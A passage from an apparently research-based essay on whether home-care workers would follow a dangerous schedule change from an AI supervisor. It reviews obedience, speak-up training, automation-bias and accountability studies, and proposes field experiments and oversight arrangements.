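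| Colleagues | Either | Someone to consult may help a worker refuse, while a team that always goes along makes refusal harder |
| Liability | Down if the worker is liable | People check orders they may have to answer for, but "the system told me to" can serve as an excuse |
| Time pressure | Mostly up | People skip checks, though busier students in the breathing-tube simulation challenged the doctor more often |

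We can't just add these effects up. Training helps only if the worker has time to think, and a knowledgeable colleague is no use to someone alone in a client's house. A job may also put strong pressure on workers both to follow routine instructions and to refuse obviously dangerous ones. The overall compliance rate would then be high even though workers refused the dangerous instructions.

### A forecast for one dangerous instruction

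Suppose a home-care agency's AI supervisor moves a diabetic client's visit to a dangerous time. It sends the change with a dozen ordinary ones and gives no reason. Declining the change would slightly lower the worker's rating. What share of home-care workers would follow the new schedule?

Hofling's interviews suggest dividing the workers into those who don't notice the danger and those who do. If everyone who misses the danger follows the instruction, then:

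share who comply = u + (1 − u) × h × m

Here *u* is the share of workers who don't notice the danger, *h* is the share of the rest who would follow the instruction if it came from a human dispatcher, and *m* adjusts for the instruction coming from an AI instead. None of these values is known for home-care workers, so each needs a range.

A range of 10 to 50 percent seems reasonable for *u*. Nearly half of Hofling's nurses missed the overdose, but home-care workers who know their clients would probably notice more often. The range for *h* is also 10 to 50 percent. Two of Rank and Jacobson's 18 nurses were ready to give an overdose of a familiar drug, and half of the resuscitation teams followed the wrong order. The rough estimate of 19 to 33 percent for Milgram's full believers falls inside that range. The range for *m* is 0.5 to 1, because people obeyed the Manitoba robot a little over half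 as often as the human, while they obeyed ChatGPT's rule and the Polish robot's orders as often as a human's.

The lowest values give 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.5, or about 15 percent. The highest give 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 × 1, or 75 percent. The middle values give about 46 percent. A result outside this range would be surprising under these conditions, but it is not a confidence interval, since the input ranges are partly guesses. Among workers who notice the danger, the forecast is 5 to 50 percent.

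The forecast could be wrong for several reasons. If workers could lose a week's pay for declining, *h* might be higher than in any of the hospital studies, where the nurses mainly risked annoying a doctor. If the AI gave a convincing false reason, some workers who noticed the danger would stop worrying about it. If workers could easily consult a nurse, the share might fall below 15 percent. The forecast also covers only a single instruction, and workers who had already seen the system make that mistake would be more alert.

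Of the three uncertainties, *u* affects the forecast most. Changing it from its lowest to its highest value, with the other two at their middle values, moves the forecast by 31 points, compared with 21 for *h* and about 10 for *m*. Most of the experiments with robots and virtual agents were designed to measure *m*, the difference between a human and a machine. For this kind of workplace instruction, it would be more useful to know how often people notice that something is wrong.

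### A study that would narrow the range

Orne and Holland concluded that researchers would have to study some questions with experiments that participants don't recognize as experiments. A home-care agency could do this ethically if its workers agreed, months in advance, to receive occasional test instructions, much as office workers agree to receive simulated phishing emails. Each worker would later receive one dangerous change to a route. A nurse would watch the system and restore the correct order as soon as the worker set off or declined, so that no client missed care. The researchers would not share individual results with the agency.

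The study would need four groups. Half the workers would receive the change from a named human dispatcher and half from the AI supervisor. Within each half, some would also see a plain warning that the client needed insulin before dinner. Nearly everyone who saw the warning would notice the danger, so their compliance would measure willingness to follow a recognizably harmful instruction. The researchers could then work out how many people had missed the danger in the groups without a warning:

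u = (A − B) / (1 − B)

Here *A* is the compliance rate without the warning and *B* is the rate with it. If 46 percent complied without the warning and 23 percent with it, about 30 percent had not noticed the problem. This method avoids asking people afterwards whether they had noticed, because those who followed the route would have good reason to say they hadn't.

With 200 workers in each group, and compliance of around 25 percent among those who saw the warning, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points between the dispatcher and the AI. The four groups would need 800 workers in total, so several agencies would have to take part. The warning might make people feel more entitled to refuse, which would make *u* look larger than it is. To check this, the researchers could show another group the same information about insulin as an ordinary line in the client's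 record, and ask them to confirm the time of the client's last dose before accepting the route.

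## Training people to refuse

Some home-care workers would follow a dangerous route because they didn't notice the danger, and others because they didn't feel able to refuse. Refusal training, which uses instruction and rehearsal to prepare people to question, stop or decline an order, could in principle help both groups. Airlines have taught crews to challenge their captains since the early 1980s, and hospitals and oil companies have since adopted similar courses. The results are mixed, and several randomized trials found no effect on behavior.

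### What people practice

Courses usually cover how to recognize a problem, what to say about it, and how to keep saying it under pressure. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* describes a 200-minute course for new nurses. They spend 40 minutes learning communication techniques, 40 minutes preparing for the simulation, and two hours practicing with virtual patients in four scenarios, each followed immediately by a discussion.

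One technique, called CUS, gives people three phrases to use as a problem gets more serious, "I am concerned," "I am uncomfortable," and "This is a safety issue." In another, the two-challenge rule, people are taught to repeat an objection if they get no adequate answer, and then to take it to someone else. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* describes the rule as a mix of assertion and inquiry. The home-care worker might say, "I'm concerned that this route delays his insulin. Do you know when he had his last dose?" If she got no good answer, she would ask again and then phone a nurse.

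Her app cannot receive either sentence, so training her to say them would achieve little unless the agency also gave her someone to say them to.

### Attitudes change more easily than behavior

In an early experiment, reported in *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (1996), 60 college students received training that focused on either attitudes or skills. Both kinds made students more favorable toward speaking up in a team, but only practice with feedback changed their behavior. This pattern has recurred in later research.

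O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, reviewed 14 attempts to get healthcare staff to speak up and found inconsistent results. In one, interns watched videos of senior doctors recalling how they had struggled to be assertive as interns. Afterwards the interns felt more positive about speaking up to seniors but did no better in exercises that tested their behavior. An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which trainee doctors' behavior improved and three that reported only that more people felt able to speak up.

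Some courses seem to work. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, Pian-Smith and colleagues used a workshop and simulated cases to make anesthesiologists better at speaking up, although they had told participants to expect chances to practice this. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainee anesthesiologists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had received only general teamwork training.

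Other trials found no overall benefit from training. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues tested 71 practicing anesthesiologists, half of them after a 50-minute workshop and half before it. The workshop made no significant difference, whether the problem came from a surgeon, a nurse or another anesthesiologist. With about 35 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a 20-point improvement, but it rules out a dramatic one. *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018) also found no overall difference among maternity nurses.

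The most informative null result comes from *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, which followed 52 respiratory therapy students at two colleges in Alberta. All had classroom teaching and in-person simulations, and half also completed an online simulation in which they had to persuade a doctor to change a patient's treatment. About two weeks later, each student walked in on an anesthesiologist who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient deteriorated. To succeed, the student had to challenge the anesthesiologist directly three times, despite being ignored and then told, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here."

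Eighteen of 23 students who had the online simulation as extra training succeeded, compared with 19 of 27 who did not have it. In a different scenario about six months later, 9 of 16 succeeded with the simulation and 10 of 18 without it. Because both groups had the ordinary teaching, the trial shows only that the simulation added little to that teaching.

The difference between the colleges was much larger. In the first scenario, 19 of 20 students succeeded at one college and 18 of 30 at the other. Staff at the more successful college pointed to an instructor who had students practice challenging authority from the start of the program. They offered this explanation after the researchers asked about the result, so it still needs testing, but repeated coaching could plausibly explain such a large gap.

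Practice also seemed to help in *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019), where 22 trainees completed four simulated cases in a week. Their speaking-up scores rose, and an added teaching session did not significantly change the increase. But every trainee practiced, so the scores may have risen partly because trainees worked out what the cases were testing.

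These trials may also undercount objections, because people often only hint at them. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, obstetricians made deliberate errors during 13 simulations, and junior staff mostly challenged them indirectly. The Alberta researchers would not have counted a hint as a success. An attentive doctor may notice a hint, but a scheduling system that accepts only a tap on a button would not register it.

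### People who don't see the mistake

In the second Alberta scenario, a doctor inserted a line into a patient's artery and broke the rules on sterility in three increasingly obvious ways. The doctor wore the wrong gloves, then put the line on an unsterile pad, then threw it in a garbage can and took it out to use. Of the 34 students, 5 identified the problem with the gloves, 6 with the pad and 15 with the garbage can.

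Many of the others said nothing because they had not noticed the violation, so a script for challenging a doctor could not have helped them. Some looked straight at the doctor or dealt with the doctor during a violation and could not remember it afterwards. Almost all of them understood why it was wrong once someone told them. They had been checking a ventilator, and the researchers suggest inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else.

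This also makes it hard to say whether the training wore off. The success rate fell from 74 percent in the first scenario to 56 percent in the second, but a third of the students did not return for the second scenario, and its error was harder to notice.

Raemer's anesthesiologists gave a similar account. They most often mentioned uncertainty about whether there was a problem as a hurdle, and they said that realizing there was one helped most. A home-care worker whose list changes while she is busy with a client may be in the same position as the students at the ventilator. Making the change stand out on the screen would help her more than assertiveness training.

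### Speaking up to someone who listens

The airline courses, known as crew resource management, teach crews to share information and challenge one another. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008) combined 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behavior. But *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), which reviewed 28 evaluations in aviation and other industries, found mixed effects on behavior and could not establish whether the training had made anyone safer. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (2017) found that most evaluations in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control had methodological weaknesses. Crews may well communicate better in training exercises, but accidents are so rare that it's hard to show that this prevents them.

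Recordings from real accidents suggest that someone usually does speak up. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that a crew member had raised a safety concern in all but two. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice that the plane was flying too slowly, while the rest of the crew concentrated on finding a light near the runway. Crews listened less to junior members than to senior ones, and people who got a poor response raised fewer concerns.

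After crew training began, around 1981, crews spent less of their conversation on safety concerns but responded to them better. Noort and colleagues suggest that people no longer had to repeat themselves. The change appeared only at airlines from countries where people are less accepting of differences in rank. Airlines also introduced the training at different times, so other changes in aviation could explain some of the change.

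All of these flights ended in accidents, so the transcripts leave out every flight that a timely warning saved and can't show how often speaking up works. They do show that speaking up isn't enough by itself. Pandolfo (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Safety listening*, a study of 412 incidents. Listening to concerns helped teams regain awareness of their situation and made the outcomes less severe. An employer who trains workers to object to an AI supervisor should therefore put at least as much effort into deciding who reads the objections and ensuring that they can act quickly.

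### Permission to stop the job

Some industries let workers halt a job without having to persuade a superior. US federal regulations (eCFR) require every offshore oil and gas operator to have a stop-work program. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be in writing. New staff learn the procedure during orientation and review it at safety meetings.

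People who have the authority to stop work don't always use it. The American Society of Safety Professionals warns that some employees may not know they have it, or when and how to use it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation.

Training that aims only to make individuals bolder may also miss much of the problem. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) ran ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and found that stopping a job depended on procedures, technical conditions and other people as well as the worker's willingness. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, point out that assertiveness training and stop-work policies don't necessarily address the most common influences on these decisions. Focus groups can identify such influences but can't measure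 how many injuries a stop-work program prevents.

### What helps people refuse without training

Seeing other people refuse had one of the largest effects in Milgram's research. In one version, the participant worked alongside two other "teachers", both actors, who quit partway through. Only 4 of the 40 participants continued to the end.

The effect is not reliable, though. When Jerry Burger partially repeated Milgram's procedure in 2009, participants who saw one actor refuse obeyed about as often as those who saw nobody refuse. A second refusal may make quitting look less like an oddity and more like a norm. Workers who take orders from an app usually can't see whether anyone else has refused. An agency could show them that two colleagues had declined the same kind of change that week, though this would also spread mistaken refusals.

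People do refuse harmful orders without an example to follow. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar had 70 participants take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks. Each participant wore headphones and heard 64 orders to give a shock and 32 orders not to, while watching the other person's hand on a screen. On average, they refused to give a shock in 22.4 percent of all trials, or about a third of the trials in which they were ordered to give one.

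The participants knew the shocks were real, which avoids the main dispute about Milgram's work, but they also knew the other person had agreed to them. Those who felt more responsible refused somewhat more often, but they rated their responsibility after the task, so refusing may have made them feel more responsible. How much they identified with the experimenter made no detectable difference, which counts against the theory that people obey because they identify with the authority and its cause.

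Employees have more to lose, and support from higher management seems to help them refuse. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* describes a survey of 110 employees who recalled a supervisor asking them to do something unethical, such as falsifying records or overcharging customers. About a third complied, a third refused and a third complied only in part. People felt able to refuse when they knew that higher management would support them. The survey relied on people's own accounts, and someone who gave in may prefer to describe a different incident, so the true compliance rate could be higher.

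Most laboratory experiments don't allow for this kind of partial compliance. One teacher, asked to pass a student so that he could play sports, offered to let him make up the missing work. The home-care worker might similarly visit the diabetic client first and then follow the rest of the new route. If her app offers only "accept" and "decline", she can't propose this, and a worker who would have negotiated may accept instead.

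### Practicing on a machine's mistakes

In all the speaking-up trials described here, people learned to challenge other people, so the trials can't show whether training makes workers more likely to refuse an AI supervisor.

Some of the reasons people don't challenge a colleague should matter less with software. The anesthesiologists in Raemer's study mentioned respect for a colleague's experience and the repercussions they expected, and people seem to worry less about being judged by an AI. They would still be unsure whether anything was wrong, and that uncertainty could get worse with a system that is usually right. A conversational system could also answer an objection with a persuasive but mistaken argument, so workers would need to practice repeating a challenge after hearing a convincing reply.

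One way to train people against automation bias is to let them see a system make mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), where 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with the help of fault-diagnosis software. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, although they didn't check everything they should have. This is better evidence than a change in attitude would be, because checking is a behavior, but people who check more can still miss an error.

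A home-care agency could do something similar by planting dangerous changes in practice schedules and telling workers right afterwards what they missed. It is hard to choose how many to plant. If one practice instruction in five is dangerous, workers will get plenty of experience, but they may return to the job suspecting far too many real instructions. Practice schedules should also include changes that look dangerous but are not, such as a later visit for a client whose daughter has already given the insulin.

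### The cost of refusing too much

Suppose a system sends workers 1,000 instructions, of which 10 are harmful. If trained workers refuse half of the harmful instructions and 2 percent of the sound ones, they refuse 5 harmful instructions and about 20 sound ones. Four out of five refusals are then mistakes, even though workers are 25 times as likely to refuse a harmful instruction as a sound one.

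Training people to refuse is worthwhile if preventing one harm outweighs blocking about four sound instructions. Delaying four cleaning visits to prevent one dangerous delay in insulin is an easy choice. The same refusal rates would be disastrous among pilots responding to collision-avoidance advisories, because refusing a sound advisory can kill everyone on board.

Better detection and greater readiness to refuse change these numbers in different ways. Let *d* be the share of harmful instructions that workers recognize, *a* the share of sound ones they wrongly suspect, and *r* the chance that they act on a suspicion. If *H* is the value of preventing one harm and *C* the cost of blocking one sound instruction, then:

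net benefit = r × (10 × d × H − 990 × a × C)

Workers who recognize 75 percent of the harmful instructions, wrongly suspect 3 percent of the harmless ones and act on two-thirds of their suspicions would produce the refusals in the example. The table shows how different kinds of training might change the result.

| Effect of training | Harmful stopped | Sound blocked | Sound blocked per harm stopped |
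|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Readiness: workers act on every suspicion | 7.5 | 30 | 4 |
| Detection: they recognize 90% and wrongly suspect 1% | 6 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Both | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |

Training workers to refuse more readily increases good and bad refusals by the same factor. If preventing one harm is worth blocking more than four legitimate instructions, workers should act on every suspicion. If it is worth less, making them readier to refuse does more damage than good, and they first need to get better at detecting harmful instructions. In this example, readiness training stops more harm than detection training, but it is the better choice only if preventing one harm is worth blocking more than about 15 legitimate instructions.

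Readiness to refuse also achieves little when people rarely notice the danger. About 15 percent of the Alberta students identified the problem with the gloves. If workers recognized harm that rarely, acting on every suspicion would stop 1.5 harmful instructions instead of 1, while blocking 10 more sound ones. Readiness training helps most where people can already see what is wrong but keep quiet about it.

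These figures are based on the assumption that training changes only what people do about suspicions they already have. Training may also lead people to act on vaguer doubts. If it raised refusals from 50 to 60 percent of harmful instructions and from 2 to 10 percent of sound ones, workers would stop one more harm and block about 79 more sound instructions.

The Alberta trial could not have detected this problem. The doctor was wrong in both of its in-person scenarios, so a student who objected to everything would have had a perfect score. A trial with an AI supervisor should count how often trained workers refuse sound instructions as well as harmful ones.

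An agency can also make mistaken refusals less disruptive by treating a refusal as a pause until a nurse has checked the instruction. If each check takes five minutes, the 25 refusals in the original example would take about two hours of a nurse's time. Similarly, the offshore rules let somebody with more authority restart the job.

The more reliable the system is, the more sound instructions workers block for each harm they stop. If only one instruction in 1,000 were harmful, the same workers would block about 40 sound instructions for every harm they stopped. In that case, practice in refusing should focus on the few changes that could seriously hurt someone.

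## Making a human visibly accountable

Having a nurse check a paused instruction is one way to make a person accountable for an AI supervisor's orders. Accountability is visible when everyone concerned can see which person is responsible for an instruction and its results. The home-care agency could tell the worker that she is responsible for what happens to her clients, regardless of the schedule. It could put a manager's name on the schedule and hold that manager responsible for every order the system sends. Or it could let the worker call a nurse, who would hear her objection before she sets off and could change the route.

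An agency could do all of these at once, but they may have opposing effects. A worker may become more careful if she has to answer for the result, but may think she doesn't need to be if she knows that a manager will answer for it.

### When the worker answers for the result

Tilker, in *Socially Responsible Behavior as a Function of Observer Responsibility and Victim Feedback* (1967), changed Milgram's procedure so that the real participant only watched. Each of 45 male students sat beside a "teacher" who gave a "learner" increasingly strong shocks, up to 375 volts. The teacher and learner were both actors. The experimenter explained the task and went to an office next door. If the student objected, the teacher worked through ten scripted replies, starting with "I think I should go on" and ending by telling him to shut up.

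Tilker told some students that they were completely responsible for the learner's well-being and others that the teacher was. He did not tell the rest who was responsible. He also varied whether students could see or hear the learner. The table shows how many of the five students in each group stepped in and ended the session.

| What the student perceived | Teacher responsible | Left open | Student responsible |
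|---|---|---|---|
| Could not see or hear the learner | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heard the learner protest | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Heard and saw the learner | 1 | 2 | 5 |

All five students who were responsible and could both see and hear the learner stopped the session, at about 250 volts on average. With only five people in the group, the true rate of stopping could be below 60 percent. Responsibility didn't noticeably help students who could only hear him. Responsibility may prompt people to act only when the harm is hard to miss, which would make it less useful to a worker looking at a list of visits.

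Tilker also told the responsible students that their decisions on procedure would be final, so they may have stepped in because they felt answerable or because they had permission to stop. An agency that holds a worker responsible for her clients but gives her no way to change the route reproduces the responsibility in Tilker's experiment without the authority.

Jerry Burger's partial repeat of Milgram's experiment provides better evidence on people who are themselves under orders. Each session ended soon after the learner's first protest at 150 volts. Burger and his colleagues later searched the transcripts for comments in which participants spontaneously took responsibility for the learner (*Alive and well after all these years*, 2011). Among those who stopped early, 66.7 percent made such a comment, compared with 12.2 percent of those who continued. If 70 percent of participants continued,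 as in the basic version of the experiment, about 70 percent of those who voiced responsibility stopped, compared with about 14 percent of everyone else.

Concern for the learner was not linked to stopping in the same way. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that people who voiced more concern needed more prods but were just as likely to go past 150 volts. So feeling sorry for a client may not be enough to make a worker refuse. However, nobody randomly assigned participants to feel responsible, and someone who has already decided to stop may say "I'm responsible" to justify stopping.

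### Accountability for checking a machine

Burger's participants knew something was wrong because the learner protested. People working with software often have to find the problem themselves, and many don't look. Skitka's *Automation* describes a flight simulation in which students had a computer aid that recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid gave six instructions that conflicted with the other instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

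Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a flight simulation to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias, checked the system's recommendations more and made better decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

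Telling professionals that they are accountable may add little. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that it made no significant difference to airline pilots in a simulator, though pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more. An earlier conference paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), similarly linked less bias to people's own sense of being accountable. Perhaps instructions work on students because students start out feeling less accountable. It is also possible that careful people tend to feel more accountable, in which case telling employees they are accountable won't make them as careful.

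Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment with 93 people, most of them psychology students, who used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognize an academic title. Some participants read a warning that similar systems make errors. Others read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

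The warning made people check more of the underlying information, and people who checked more tended to choose better applicants. The message about responsibility did not increase checking, although people who read it felt more responsible. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, people may need to believe there is an error to find before responsibility makes them search for it. A worker whose scheduling system is almost always right has little reason to expect an error.

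Checking also takes effort that often goes unpaid. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much overreliance on AI advice to incentives that make checking a poor use of people's time, and reports that changing the incentives significantly reduced it. If the agency holds the home-care worker responsible for her clients' health but lowers her rating whenever she runs late, the two demands can conflict, and she may well put punctuality first because it affects her hours the following week.

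### When a manager's name is on the orders

A manager who must answer for the system's orders has a reason to check them before they go out. The same manager's name could also make workers more willing to follow the orders that slip through. Which effect is larger determines whether the arrangement prevents harm:

share of harmful orders carried out = (1 − c) × f

Here *c* is the share of harmful orders that the manager catches, and *f* is the share of the remaining ones that workers follow. The middle forecast for a dangerous schedule change was that 46 percent of workers would follow it. If adding a manager's name raised that to 60 percent, the manager would have to catch about 23 percent of harmful orders to keep workers from following more of them than before. If the name had no effect on workers, catching any harmful orders would reduce the number followed.

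Catching 23 percent would be hard for a manager responsible for 40 workers who each receive 30 instructions a day, because that makes 1,200 instructions to check. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take six hours and 40 minutes, and 20 seconds is probably too short to discover that a client needs insulin before dinner. In practice, the manager would have to check only changes that could seriously hurt someone, which requires a reliable way to pick them out.

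Distance could make a manager less careful too. In one version of Milgram's experiment, another person pressed the switches while the participant did a different part of the job. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions* gives an obedience rate of 92.5 percent for that version, compared with the usual 65 percent. Those participants were subordinates, so the figure doesn't apply directly to managers, but a manager who approves orders from an office is also one step removed from what happens to the client.

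Several findings suggest that a manager's name would raise *f*. Milgram's experimenter told participants who asked that he was responsible for any harm, and people in the robot experiments cited their trust in the researchers behind the robot. When Tilker asked students in the "teacher responsible" groups why they hadn't stepped in, most said that the teacher was responsible for the learner's condition and that they had expected him to act. But the table shows that 4 of those 15 students did step in, compared with 2 of the 15 who had no clear instructions, so naming somebody else did not reliably make people passive.

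People may also be less careful when they shift responsibility to the machine itself. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI, which explained its recommendations to some of them. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with switching less often from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to hold it more responsible and trust its competence more, and both were associated with switching to wrong answers more often. The experiment varied only the explanations, so it can't show that the shift in responsibility caused the errors.

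### Who people blame afterwards

A manager will probably be more careful if other people would blame the manager for a bad order, and experiments on how people divide blame suggest that they would. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible for its wrongdoing than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one.

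*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people would be blamed less when an AI seemed humanlike. In the last of three studies, 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Half read about an AI called Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", who could make intentional decisions, and the rest read about an unnamed algorithm. In both versions, the company's AI management team and the algorithm made the final decisions on which videos were safe. Participants then divided 100 percent of the responsibility.

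| Party | Share with "Tony" | Share with unnamed AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| AI management team | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| Programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Company | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| Government | 11.1% | 11.2% |

The management team received the largest share of the blame in both versions, and giving the AI a personality barely changed that share. The company's share fell by about six points. That drop and the AI's gain were only just statistically significant, even though Joo used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. In another study, participants rated each party separately, so blaming one didn't require them to blame another less. A humanlike AI received more blame, but the company did not receive significantly less.

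A company might therefore escape a little blame by giving its AI supervisor a name, but it can't count on that. More usefully for the home-care agency, people seem ready to hold managers responsible when they know the managers had a say in the final decision. Blame after a disaster is still weak evidence of how carefully a manager would check orders beforehand, because managers may not expect one.

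### What a reachable person needs

In Tilker's experiment, 7 of the 13 students who ended the session did so by calling in the experimenter from next door. With someone to call, they could stop the shocks without overpowering the teacher or working out how to turn off the machine. The home-care agency could similarly have the worker's app connect her to a nurse before she accepts a doubtful route.

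This also uses the nurse's time much better than checking every order. In the earlier example, checking the 25 instructions that workers refused would take about two hours, while checking all 1,000 would take more than 80 hours. But the nurse would never hear about five harmful instructions that nobody questioned, so the agency would still need to check some high-risk orders itself.

Asking the nurse is useful only if the nurse has time to answer. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. The agency must also decide what happens when nobody answers. If the new route takes effect after five minutes without an answer, a busy nurse approves it by default. Keeping the old route until someone answers would usually be safer for a diabetic client, though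 not when the system has moved a visit forward because another client has fallen.

The nurse also needs information from sources other than the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. Expertise helped, but a nurse who reads the system's recommendation first could still repeat its mistake.

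One remedy is to have the nurse look at the client's record and hear the worker's objection first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this kind of sequence by asking people to judge defendants either before or after seeing an AI's erroneous assessment. People were less accurate when they saw it first.

Finally, the nurse needs the power to reverse the order, and the worker needs an easy way to ask for a reversal. An appeals process that looks daunting, like the one for Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, may go unused. A nurse who can only pass a complaint to the software vendor helps little more than a complaint form would, since the worker must set off before anyone replies.

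### Taking the blame for the machine

A person without that time, information and power may serve mainly as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, even when that operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, automated systems affected what the operators could see and do.

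Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found the pattern that Elish's argument predicts. They had 250 people read about a partially automated car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the car about 65 points less.

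Participants recognized that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame those drivers less or the manufacturer more. They put about as much blame on a driver whose mind had wandered as on one who had chosen to look for a podcast. The participants were judging an imaginary crash, and more than half had never driven such a car. But *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* (2022) points to a similar problem in the workplace, where managers may blame users for bad outcomes even when those users were right to trust the system.

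Many of Beckers and colleagues' participants thought that the driver had chosen to use the automation and should have known that it could fail, which is an objection to Elish's argument. This objection has some force when applied to someone who buys a car, but much less when applied to a home-care worker whose agency chose the software, or to a nurse whom the agency has assigned to answer calls from 200 workers.

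Philosophers have also questioned whether automation leaves nobody truly responsible. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that machines such as automated cars collaborate with the people who initiate, supervise and manage them, so there is less reason to worry about a gap in responsibility. Elish could accept this and still object to how people divide the responsibility. An agency director who buys the system and decides how many nurses to employ has a much larger role in managing it than the nurse on duty.

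### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues, as a broader objection, that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies may then do harm by reassuring the public and letting agencies adopt flawed systems without fixing them. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the human who was supposed to catch it.

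An experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* gives some support to this worry. Participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. When they had to hand over the decision completely, 66 percent chose the algorithm. Letting them adjust its recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in the result, but made the final decisions less accurate. People may accept a system more readily because a human can correct it, even if the corrections make its decisions less accurate.

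The evidence on accountability partly answers Green. In several of the simulations, people checked automated advice more carefully when they were held accountable for their accuracy, so human oversight doesn't have to fail. But the radiologists and the people using the hiring dashboard show how easily it can still fail, so a policy that only requires a human somewhere in the process offers very little assurance.

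A phone line for objections also differs from the review that Green criticizes. The reviewer doesn't have to search mostly correct decisions for a rare mistake, because a worker who knows the client has already pointed to one. But the agency could still use the phone number to reassure clients about a dangerous scheduling system. Green's proposal would address this by requiring government agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. A home-care agency could apply the same standard by planting test errors and publishing how quickly nurses answered and how many errors they reversed.

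### Comparing the arrangements under an AI supervisor

On balance, the evidence favors giving workers someone to call who can reverse an order. Holding workers accountable seems to help when they can see the harm and are free to act, and a nurse on the phone can give them missing information and permission to refuse. A named manager would be most useful as the person responsible for whether that phone line works, including how many nurses are on duty. The evidence for this combination is still indirect, because most of the experiments used students and Wilkins cautions that it's unclear whether older findings on accountability apply to today's automation.

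A direct test could randomly assign home-care workers to five groups, all with the same AI supervisor and the same client records:

- Nobody in particular answers for the orders.
- Each worker must explain the results for her clients afterwards.
- A named manager checks the orders and answers for them.
- A nurse answers calls within two minutes and can reverse an order.
- A nurse answers just as quickly but can only give advice.

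Comparing the two nurse groups would show whether the power to reverse an order matters or whether workers mainly need someone to talk to. Like the earlier proposal to compare a dispatcher with an AI supervisor, this study would need about 200 workers in each group, with the same advance consent and safety checks for the test orders. The researchers should also count how many sound orders each arrangement blocks or delays.

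The overall result for the group with a named manager would reflect both the manager's checking and the effect of the name on workers. To separate these effects, the researchers could have the manager check every order but show the name to only half of the workers. If those workers followed more of the harmful orders that the manager had missed than the other workers did, seeing the name would be making them less careful.

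## Legal protections and limits on what systems may order

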